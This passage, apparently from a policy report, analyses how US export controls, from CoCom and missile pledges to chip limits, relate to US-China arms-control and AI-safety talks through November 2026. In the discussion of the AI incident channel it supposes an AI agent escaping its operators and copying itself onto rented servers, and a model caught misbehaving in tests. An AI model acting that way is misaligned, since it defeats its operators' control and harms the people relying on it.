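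### Satellites and reactors for Chinese promises

Washington also used technology as an incentive for China. According to Phenomenal World, the Reagan administration offered China more high-technology trade if it stopped selling missiles in the Middle East. The administration had moved China into the same export category as Western Europe and Japan in 1983, and the value of approved licences rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985.

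In the 1990s the exchanges centred on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of voluntary guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In 1991 the United States restricted sales of satellites and high-speed computers to China over missile transfers to Pakistan. China tentatively promised to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted the restrictions in March 1992. That November, China delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a report for Congress. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan in September.

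Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993 and lifted them after China renewed its promise in October 1994. It was still unclear what China had promised. A 1996 State Department paper said that China would follow both the guidelines and their list of controlled items. In 2000, a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines.

The largest exchange came in November 2000. The Clinton administration had concluded, after eight years, that Chinese organisations had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles. It agreed to waive the resulting sanctions, resume processing satellite licences and discuss extending an agreement on commercial space launches. China promised to issue missile export rules and not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Kan cites a newspaper report that a Chinese company sent 12 shipments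 of missile parts to Pakistan in the first months of 2001. That September, the new Bush administration put sanctions on another Chinese company, which again blocked satellite sales.

China published the promised export rules in August 2002, two months before a summit. The trade had shifted from whole missiles towards parts and technical help, but in 2011 US intelligence was still reporting that Chinese suppliers, mainly private companies, were helping Pakistan's missile programme. The exchanges produced laws and some restraint, though much less than Washington thought it had secured. By 2006 some Chinese arms companies under sanctions were asking for American training in export compliance, which Kan takes as evidence that sanctions had worked.

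A similar exchange over nuclear technology went somewhat better. A 1985 agreement allowed American companies to sell reactors to China, but only after the president certified China's conduct. In May 1996 China promised to export nuclear goods only to sites under international safeguards. In 1997 it issued nuclear export rules, joined an international committee on nuclear trade and promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. Clinton made the certification in 1998.

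US intelligence reports initially said that the Iran promise appeared to be holding, but a report published in February 2001 dropped this assessment. Two years later the director of central intelligence warned that Chinese firms might be backing away from the promise. China signed a contract with Pakistan for a second power reactor in May 2004, shortly before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules would otherwise have barred the sale. It later agreed to build more reactors there over American objections. The Iran promise initially held better than the missile promises, perhaps partly because a nuclear project is large and usually involves state companies, whereas a trading firm can ship missile parts unnoticed.

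China also cooperated when Washington offered no relief from sanctions. While the US government repeatedly penalised Chinese companies in the 2000s and early 2010s, China hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, voted for several rounds of UN sanctions against North Korea and Iran, and in 2013 published a long list of goods banned from export to North Korea. Washington often found China's enforcement inadequate. But a nuclear North Korea threatened stability on China's border, so China had a reason to act even without American concessions.

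### The 2015 promise on cyber-theft

By 2015 the Obama administration had spent years complaining that Chinese hackers were stealing trade secrets from American companies. In April it created a new sanctions power, and shortly before President Xi's visit that September, officials told reporters they were preparing to use it. During the visit both presidents promised that their governments would not conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of their companies. The administration did not impose the sanctions.

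Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It prohibited theft intended to give companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months, but the decline had started in 2014, before the agreement. American indictments of Chinese officers and a reorganisation of China's military may also have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing Beijing of breaking the agreement.

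The case suggests that a credible threat can quickly produce a signed agreement and perhaps a period of restraint. It is a poor model for AI commitments that would have to last for years, particularly if they used terms such as "misuse" without defining how either side could establish that misuse had occurred.

### When Beijing stopped talking

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending climate talks, several military channels and cooperation against crime and drugs. The first package of chip controls came two months later, so it cannot have been the reason.

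The United States and China twice agreed to resume talks soon after Washington imposed or tightened chip controls, which suggests that the controls do not decide whether the two governments talk. President Biden and President Xi agreed to restart climate talks in November 2022, about five weeks after the first package of controls, and military talks in November 2023, about four weeks after BIS tightened the rules. Beijing may have been unhappy about the controls both times, but it wanted stable relations enough to go ahead. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and proliferation because of US weapons sales to Taiwan.

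Taiwan had played the same role earlier. After the United States sold fighters to Taiwan in 1992, China withdrew from talks on arms control in the Middle East. In 2000, according to press reports that Kan cites, Chinese officials warned that their missile exports would continue if the United States gave Taiwan missile defences.

Sanctions have sometimes obstructed contact. In June 2023 Beijing refused a meeting between the two countries' defence ministers while China's minister, Li Shangfu, was under US sanctions for buying Russian weapons. Beijing had also objected to drug cooperation while a Chinese police forensic institute remained on the Entity List. Washington removed the institute in November 2023, cooperation resumed, and the following year China began controlling three chemicals used to make fentanyl. This is the closest precedent for exchanging chips for cooperation on AI safety,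 because Washington lifted an export restriction and gained help against criminals. But removing one institute was a much smaller concession than allowing exports of advanced chips would be, and in 2025 President Trump imposed tariffs on China, saying it was still doing too little about fentanyl.

An established channel can also fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A line for AI accidents could fail in the same way if Beijing blamed Washington for the accident, or thought that answering would look like accepting American behaviour.

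The table sets the negotiated cases side by side.

| Case | American restriction | What the other side agreed to | Linked to the restriction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | CoCom embargo | A crisis line and fewer kinds of nuclear test | No | Lasted |
| SALT, 1972 and 1979 | CoCom, eased and later tightened | Limits on missile launchers | Loosely | Broadly observed until 1986 |
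| INF Treaty, 1987 | CoCom, while tightening | Destroying missiles and admitting inspectors | No | Both sides destroyed the missiles |
| Jackson-Vanik, 1975 | Higher tariffs and limits on credits | Nothing | Yes | Moscow rejected the trade agreement |
| Missile pledges, 1992 to 2000 | Satellites and, at first, computers | Limits on missile exports | Yes | Fewer whole missiles, but parts continued |
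| Nuclear certification, 1998 | Ban on reactor sales | Export rules and no new projects in Iran | Yes | Partly held |
| Cyber promise, 2015 | Threat of sanctions | No commercial hacking | Yes | Brief restraint |
| Drug cooperation, 2023 | Entity List | Renewed work against traffickers | Yes | New chemical controls, then more disputes |

Most of the agreements that lasted dealt with dangers both governments already wanted to reduce. The promises Washington obtained with rewards or threats were kept less reliably. Linkage may not be the reason, because Washington tended to use rewards and threats when the other government had little reason of its own to comply. Chinese companies made money from missile exports and gained from stolen secrets, but nobody in Beijing would profit if a criminal used AI to make a pathogen. Misuse is therefore closer to the dangers behind the 1963 agreements. China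 would give up more by accepting limits on developing advanced models.

### Does China refuse arms control when it is behind?

McGuire thinks China will not accept real limits on AI while it believes it can catch up. He notes that it has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping its commitments. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Kimmel also thinks China is racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

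The Chinese argument is stronger than this summary suggests, because a freeze preserves the advantage of a country that has several times as many weapons. In 2025 independent analysts put the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American military stockpile at about 3,700. Inspections are also riskier for the weaker side, because a small force survives an attack partly by staying hidden. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it says the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce theirs first. When Washington pressed China to join US-Russian talks in 2020, the Chinese official Fu Cong said it would be happy to take part if the United States came down to China's level.

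This argument has become less persuasive as China has more than doubled its arsenal since 2010 without offering to discuss a limit at any level. But China has accepted other kinds of arms control while behind the United States. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes international inspections, in 1997. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 after 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. That year it also signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which neither country has ratified.

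China has therefore been more willing to accept rules that apply to everyone, or that stop weapons spreading to others, than limits on forces it is still building. In 1963 it denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as an attempt to protect the existing powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. The Soviet Union similarly signed the 1963 agreements when it had far fewer warheads than the United States, but accepted limits on launchers only after it had nearly caught up.

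If the pattern holds for AI, Beijing would resist a limit on the compute used to train models but might accept common rules against helping terrorists make biological weapons. The 2024 US-Chinese statement that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons fits the pattern, since it did not limit either country's arsenal. McGuire accepts that the statement was sensible but doubts that Washington or Beijing would give up AI in any other military field.

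### How far the comparison goes

The earlier cases differ most from today's dispute in how the restricted goods relate to the danger. CoCom restricted exports of machine tools, electronics and similar goods to the Soviet Union, while SALT covered missiles the Soviets had already built. Moscow could therefore limit its missiles without giving up anything the embargo was meant to deny it. With AI, the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and a demanding safety agreement might also limit how China used them. Chinese officials could reasonably see such an agreement as an extension of the export controls, so it may be harder to separate from them than arms control was from CoCom.

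By the time of SALT, the United States and the Soviet Union were also close to parity. Each could destroy the other whatever the other did, so a few hundred more missiles would have changed little. China trails the United States in AI, and if either government thinks a lead of several months could be decisive, it will be reluctant to slow down.

Chips are commercial goods, sold in far greater numbers and to far more customers than nuclear weapons. American companies lose sales under the controls and lobby against them, which gives Beijing some reason to expect Washington to loosen them without an agreement. The chip trade is also harder to police than the missile trade, because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad without importing any.

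Verification would be harder too. SALT limited launchers partly because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but satellites cannot show how capable an AI model is. In the 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Mallaby assumed that Chinese models were three to six months behind, while McGuire said their position was "a little hard to say" and later wrote of an eight-month gap. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same hardware.

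## What happened in the official AI talks, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI since the chip controls began, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Most of the promises on AI came from the two countries' presidents, who met six times between November 2023 and November 2026. Each government usually publishes its own account of a meeting within a day or two. These accounts are better evidence of what each side wanted on the record than of what people said in the room. Where both governments published the same commitment, there is little reason to doubt that they made it.

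### From Woodside to Geneva

President Biden and President Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, four weeks after BIS tightened the chip limits. According to the White House, both affirmed the need for government experts to meet about the risks of advanced AI. Xi also told Biden that export controls and sanctions harmed China's legitimate interests and were meant to hold back its development. Biden replied that the United States would continue to keep its advanced technology from uses that threatened its security. Xi agreed to the talks without getting any change in the controls.

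Two weeks earlier, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. In it, 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable AI models might cause catastrophic harm, but they made no specific binding commitments.

The pattern continued in 2024. In a phone call on 2 April, Xi warned Biden that China would not stand by if Washington insisted on suppressing its high-technology development, but the two agreed to go ahead with the AI talks. On 26 April, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that the first round would take place within weeks. On 7 May, the Commerce Department withdrew some of the licences that allowed American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm to sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. The decision therefore had little to do with training AI, but Beijing objected to it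 publicly. Its delegation still arrived in Geneva the following week. On 14 May, the day of the talks, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50 per cent.

The Geneva meeting lasted a day. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. The American side described its approach to AI risk and affirmed the need for open lines of communication. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance and offered to work towards common global standards. Both governments called the exchange constructive.

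### Who went to Geneva, and who complained

The two governments' statements only partly support the account American commentators often give of the Geneva talks as a mismatch, in which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips.

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Both were policy officials. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. On the Chinese side, the White House listed six bodies:

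- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the office of the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

Only two of the six agencies are diplomatic bodies. The Cyberspace Administration was then the closest thing China had to an AI regulator, because companies had to pass its security review before offering chatbots to the public. Beijing probably would not have brought all these agencies to Switzerland if it had wanted only to protest.

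But a diplomat, Yang Tao, led the Chinese side. He headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania and did not specialize in AI. The list also names only the agencies, not the people they sent. A science ministry can send a researcher who tests models or an official who handles foreign visits, so American participants who remember a room full of generalists may be right about the people they met. Beijing did not send only diplomats, but it is possible, though unproven, that its delegation knew less about the technology.

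China did complain about the controls at the first meeting. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's website, reports that the Chinese delegation made clear its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" in AI. The complaint takes up one sentence near the end of the account, after passages on AI's risks, its economic uses and global governance. It doesn't mention chips by name, though the meaning would have been clear.

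The White House said the American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Its statement did not mention China's objection to the export controls, and the Chinese statement did not mention the American concerns about Chinese misuse.

This makes the Geneva meeting weaker evidence that the export controls spoil technical talks. The controls were one of two grievances raised there, and the American grievance concerned misuse of AI by the Chinese state, which is not a danger the two governments share. Neither account shows how long either side spent on its complaint, or whether the complaints displaced useful discussion.

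### The Lima statement

The only substantive promise from the Biden years came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently. Both governments included this in their published accounts.

The United States had adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022. In early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, so Beijing took at least six months to agree. During those months Washington continued to restrict China's access to chips. The Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers from 11 November, after one of its chips turned up in a Huawei processor. Xi made the nuclear statement in Lima five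 days after the order took effect.

The statement therefore shows that China could agree with the United States on an AI danger just after a new restriction. But China gave up very little by agreeing. Both sides already wanted to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war, neither had to change its forces, and neither can check whether the other complies. The 1963 hotline also dealt with a danger both sides wanted to avoid, but it required them to build something.

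In the United Nations General Assembly, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and neither is binding.

### Twenty-eight months without a round

American and Chinese officials discussed a second round in 2024, but it did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. The next round came 28 months after the Geneva talks.

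The chip controls are one possible reason. On 2 December 2024, two weeks after Lima, BIS issued its restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. The United States issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, introduced a licence requirement for the H20 in April, and in September extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

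The new administration's view of AI safety better explains most of the period. In 2025 it was mostly the United States that did not want to negotiate about AI risk. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai.

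Relations were also bad in general. American tariffs on Chinese goods rose as high as 145 per cent in 2025 (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026). Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Xi named AI there as one area where the two countries might cooperate, but they made no agreement on AI safety.

Busan was the only one of the six summits where Washington clearly relaxed an export control. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, the administration delayed its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies until 10 November 2026. In return, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Beijing thus got the rule delayed by threatening to cut off minerals, and didn't need to offer AI safety commitments. The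 Trump administration hadn't asked for any, so the summit doesn't show whether Beijing would have given them.

The same problem affects the easing of January 2026, when BIS began reviewing H200 sales case by case. The two governments announced nothing about AI safety for the next four months. That silence is weak evidence about whether the controls were the main thing keeping Beijing from talks, because Washington was not yet inviting it to any. The easing may also have been worth less to Beijing than it appeared. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop competing chips.

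### Beijing and the Mythos announcement

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. He and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also traces the plan for talks to that summit.

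*US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, went further at the time, reporting that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models. The Beijing outcome is best counted as a decision to talk, because neither government published any such guardrails and in November Trump spoke of them as something he and Xi were still going to do.

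The Next Web reports that Trump confirmed to journalists on his plane that both AI guardrails and sales of H200 chips had been on the agenda at the same summit. MLex described the future of those sales as uncertain when the summit ended. The presidents had therefore agreed to an AI dialogue without resolving the chip question. If Beijing had been insisting on better chip terms before it would talk, the summit would have been an obvious time to say so.

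The Chinese government received Trump and agreed to the dialogue even though Washington had not become friendlier in the meantime. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile US steps around the visit, including sanctions on Chinese oil refineries and a memo in which Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

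In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. It gave the model only to selected companies so that they could repair their software first. Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. Five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to the AI dialogue.

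This sequence makes Mythos a plausible cause, and Bessent's role makes it more plausible. He had to worry about an AI attack on American banks, and he was already the administration's lead official on China, in regular contact with Beijing. This explanation also fits McGuire's argument that nuclear rivals negotiated seriously only after the Cuban missile crisis had scared them, although Mythos was an announcement and no one had died.

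At most, Mythos explains why AI safety came up at the summit, since Trump had already accepted Xi's invitation in November 2025. Xi had also raised AI cooperation in Busan, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, so Beijing was apparently already open to the idea. Talks carry little risk even for a distrustful government, so Beijing would not have needed a scare to agree to them. Washington is more likely to have changed its mind, since it had avoided the subject for over a year.

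If that is right, it is still unknown whether Mythos makes firmer commitments more or less likely. In the invented bargaining example, distrust left the safety agreement worth −0.8 to China. If a greater danger raised the agreement's protective value from 10 to 11, the agreement would be worth 0.2 to China. But Anthropic did not offer Mythos to Chinese companies, which use many of the same operating systems and browsers. A Chinese official could have concluded that Americans now held a powerful means of attack and that China needed more chips to match it. That would make Beijing more eager to discuss the danger but less willing to accept limits on its own models.

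Some American arguments for the talks also gave Chinese officials a reason for suspicion. In July 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former officials' argument that AI safety talks offered Washington insight into Beijing's "advances, risks and vulnerabilities". This is a sensible way to persuade a sceptical Congress, but to a Chinese reader it describes exploitation that Beijing's security services are supposed to prevent.

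### New York and Washington

The first round under Trump took place in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, to discuss trade. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the trade talks in several sentences and adds at the end that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

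China's commerce ministry gave the session more weight a few days later. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes a ministry spokesman who called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The phrase is strictly accurate because the Geneva talks were outside that mechanism. But the spokesman was also counting New York as a first dialogue, and no Chinese or American official presented it as the second round that had been pending since 2024.

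The change of forum affects whether AI safety and export controls can be kept separate. The Geneva delegations met only to discuss AI. The New York talks were led by the two governments' main trade negotiators, who also handle tariffs, rare earths and each side's complaints about the other's restrictions. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, had observed that the new US-Chinese Board of Trade covered only "non-sensitive goods" and left out chips, AI and export controls. The AI dialogue went instead to the trade consultations that He and Bessent lead, where only the negotiators' own restraint keeps the subjects apart. Senior negotiators can get things done, so the arrangement may help, but it also makes it easy for anyone who wants to link AI safety to export controls to do so. Neither government has reported whether the two sides discussed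 chips during the AI part of the New York talks.

The Washington summit produced the clearest commitments since Lima. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version. The two texts match almost word for word on AI, and neither mentions chips. The two sides set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", promised a further exchange by or in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

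The incident channel is the closest the talks have come to a working arrangement. Bessent focused on it in the meetings before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz also notes that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. An escaped agent that copies itself onto rented servers seems an obvious case, and a model that a criminal has misused, or one that a developer caught misbehaving in a test, might seem one too. But a government that wanted to stay quiet could decide that none of these qualified.

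*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted during the visit that Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public while his officials discussed them with China. This is a reason to treat the September text as the work of a few officials, above all Bessent, whose successors may not share their interest in it.

### November 2026: a speech, a chip rule and a summit

In the weeks before the next summit, the same officials were now handling both cooperation and restriction. On 6 November He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer. China expressed "serious concern" over recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), and the two sides agreed to keep using the trade consultations.

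On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he said there should be no illusions about the countries' differences on AI, and that they would advance the new dialogue in Shenzhen. He said its purposes were to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control, warn each other of serious incidents and share good practice in testing advanced models. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting exchanges on testing models "before their release".

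The point about testing went beyond the September text. RAND has warned that such tests can help train dangerous models, so exchanging them would also be riskier. China has not published any agreement to exchange tests, so for now this is an American proposal.

Less than a week later, BIS issued its limit on renting compute to Chinese companies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* names the Treasury and State departments among those that helped draft it. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China for the US, also runs a department that helped write the latest restriction on Chinese AI.

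Beijing protested the rule but went ahead with the summit. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. On 18 November Xi greeted Trump at Shenzhen airport with an embrace, which Chinese leaders rarely do. The next day he told Trump that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The Chinese account of the summit included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

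The American view of the meeting's outcome is harder to establish. The US government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the summit. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was surprising because Trump had opposed regulating AI. It followed a wave of technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He said in the same briefing that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept selling it none, so he evidently did not think he had to offer better chips in exchange for the guardrails.

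On the same day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Such an agreement would go well beyond the one in Lima, which promised human control only over nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's word. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks, and the remarks by Xi that China published concern human control of AI in general. Bessent's description does not belong on the list of agreements until Beijing confirms it.

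The November exchange that both governments had promised is also uncertain. The Korea Times guessed in September that it meant the Shenzhen summit itself. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gives 27 November as the date of a separate round, which officials were preparing within the trade consultations. If the date is right, the round was set for after the summit and the new chip rule. It is unconfirmed whether the round went ahead, who took part, or whether anyone raised chips. If Beijing cancelled it, that would be the first time it had called off an AI round soon after a new control. If the round took place, it would be useful to know which Chinese ministries sent people, since a delegation of only trade officials would have little to say about testing models.

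Relations remained mixed. Africanews reports that by 25 November China was objecting to plans for new American tariffs, and the two presidents were due to meet again in December. Their trade truce will expire in January unless they extend it.

### The controls and the talks side by side

The table pairs the main changes in the controls with the next step that the two governments took on AI.

| Change in the controls | Direction | Next step on AI | Time between |
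|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first package | Tighter | Woodside, November 2023 | 13 months |
| October 2023: wider chip limits | Tighter | Woodside, November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| May 2024: some Huawei licences withdrawn | Tighter | Geneva, May 2024 | 1 week |
| November 2024: TSMC told to stop some shipments | Tighter | Lima, November 2024 | 5 days |
| December 2024: memory and equipment | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | 17 months |
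| January 2025: Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | 16 months |
| April 2025: licence needed for the H20 | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | 13 months |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | 10 months |
| September 2025: affiliates of listed companies | Tighter | Beijing, May 2026 | 7 months |
| November 2025: affiliates rule suspended | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | 6 months |
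| January 2026: H200 sales considered | Looser | Beijing, May 2026 | 4 months |
| November 2026: limit on rented compute | Tighter | Shenzhen, November 2026 | 3 or 4 days |

The four shortest intervals in the table all follow a tightening, and no step on AI came within four months of an easing. The calendar explains this pattern better than the idea that tighter controls prompt talks. The Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen meetings all took place around the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November, and BIS has tended to issue its large packages between October and December. The two governments had also scheduled the Geneva round before Washington withdrew the Huawei licences.

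The intervals are therefore less informative than what Beijing did when a new restriction came just before a meeting it had already agreed to. This happened four times, and Beijing went ahead with the meeting each time. It cancelled talks over Taiwan in 2022 and again two months after Geneva, but there is no public sign that it has ever cancelled AI talks over chips.

China has retaliated in other ways, responding to the December 2024 package by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, and to the affiliates rule by widening its controls on rare earths. Both measures hurt American companies directly, and the rare earth controls helped win a concession. Skipping an AI meeting would have hurt Washington much less, especially in 2025, when Washington did not want one.

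Beijing may even attend the talks because of the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis quoted in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, thinks Chinese officials see divisions within the American administration behind the latest restrictions. That would give them good reason to stay close to Trump to prevent further restrictions. On this reading, the warm reception in Shenzhen, including Xi's words on AI, was partly an effort to contain the dispute over chips. The controls would then make China more willing to attend talks without making it more willing to commit to anything.

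The two governments agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 and on an incident channel in 2026, both under export controls much stricter than those of October 2022. This weakens the claim that no AI agreement is possible while the controls stand. Defenders of the claim can reasonably answer that neither agreement is substantive, since the nuclear statement affirmed what each side was likely to do anyway and the channel was still a plan in November 2026.

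It is much harder to tell whether the controls limit agreement to easy matters, because the record contains only easy matters. Neither government has publicly asked the other to admit inspectors to a data centre, disclose the results of dangerous-capability tests or limit the training of a model, so there is no refusal that could show whether the controls were the reason. There is also no period of talks without controls to compare with, because the two governments held no formal talks on AI before October 2022, and Washington has restricted advanced chips ever since. The seven rows of the table that end in Beijing amount to one observation, and the whole series contains only five different steps.

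With so few cases, each one could also have another explanation. Biden wanted stable relations after the balloon incident in 2023. Trump wanted a successful visit to Beijing, and Mythos may have persuaded his officials to add AI to the agenda. The leaders' interest in each other's goodwill predicts the dates of the talks better than the state of the controls does, since every summit but Busan, five of the six, produced some promise about AI. But those promises may reflect what presidents like to announce more than what their governments will do.

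The incident channel could provide a better test. If an agent developed by a Chinese company escaped its operators and began to spread through servers abroad, Chinese officials could give a useful warning only by disclosing what the model could do, and perhaps where the company had trained it and on which chips. This information would go to Bessent, whose department helped write the rule on rented compute, and some of it might be evidence that the company had broken that rule. American officials would not face the same risk, because China has no comparable control over what American developers may buy. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance not to use warnings to enforce their export rules, but they have not announced any such agreement.

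## The Chinese claim that safety talks serve containment

The fear that American officials would use an incident report to enforce their chip rules is part of a wider suspicion in China that the United States talks about AI safety in order to hold China back. Some people in China say that the chip controls contradict the offer to cooperate. Others expect Washington to cite AI safety as its next reason for restricting Chinese companies. Since September 2026, many have also said that American calls to slow AI development would lock in the American lead. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

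It also matters who makes these claims. Xi's speeches set the line that officials follow, and ministry spokesmen state government policy. State media are a looser guide to policy. China Daily is the official English-language newspaper, while Global Times is a combative tabloid that often goes further than the foreign ministry. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has often hinted at Beijing's position in trade disputes. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Fudan University in Shanghai speak for themselves, although some advise the government and all write within political limits. Foreign readers sometimes confuse these sources. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Xi with calling an American proposal a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from a Global Times editorial.

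### The controls and the offer to cooperate

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after BIS tightened its chip limits. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct AI development in other countries. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials use for sanctions and export controls, that disrupt the supply chain. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, quotes another passage from the initiative that supports United Nations discussions on an international institution to govern AI. The document therefore contains both Beijing's complaint about export controls and its offer to cooperate on AI governance, and Xi repeated both to Biden at Woodside a month later.

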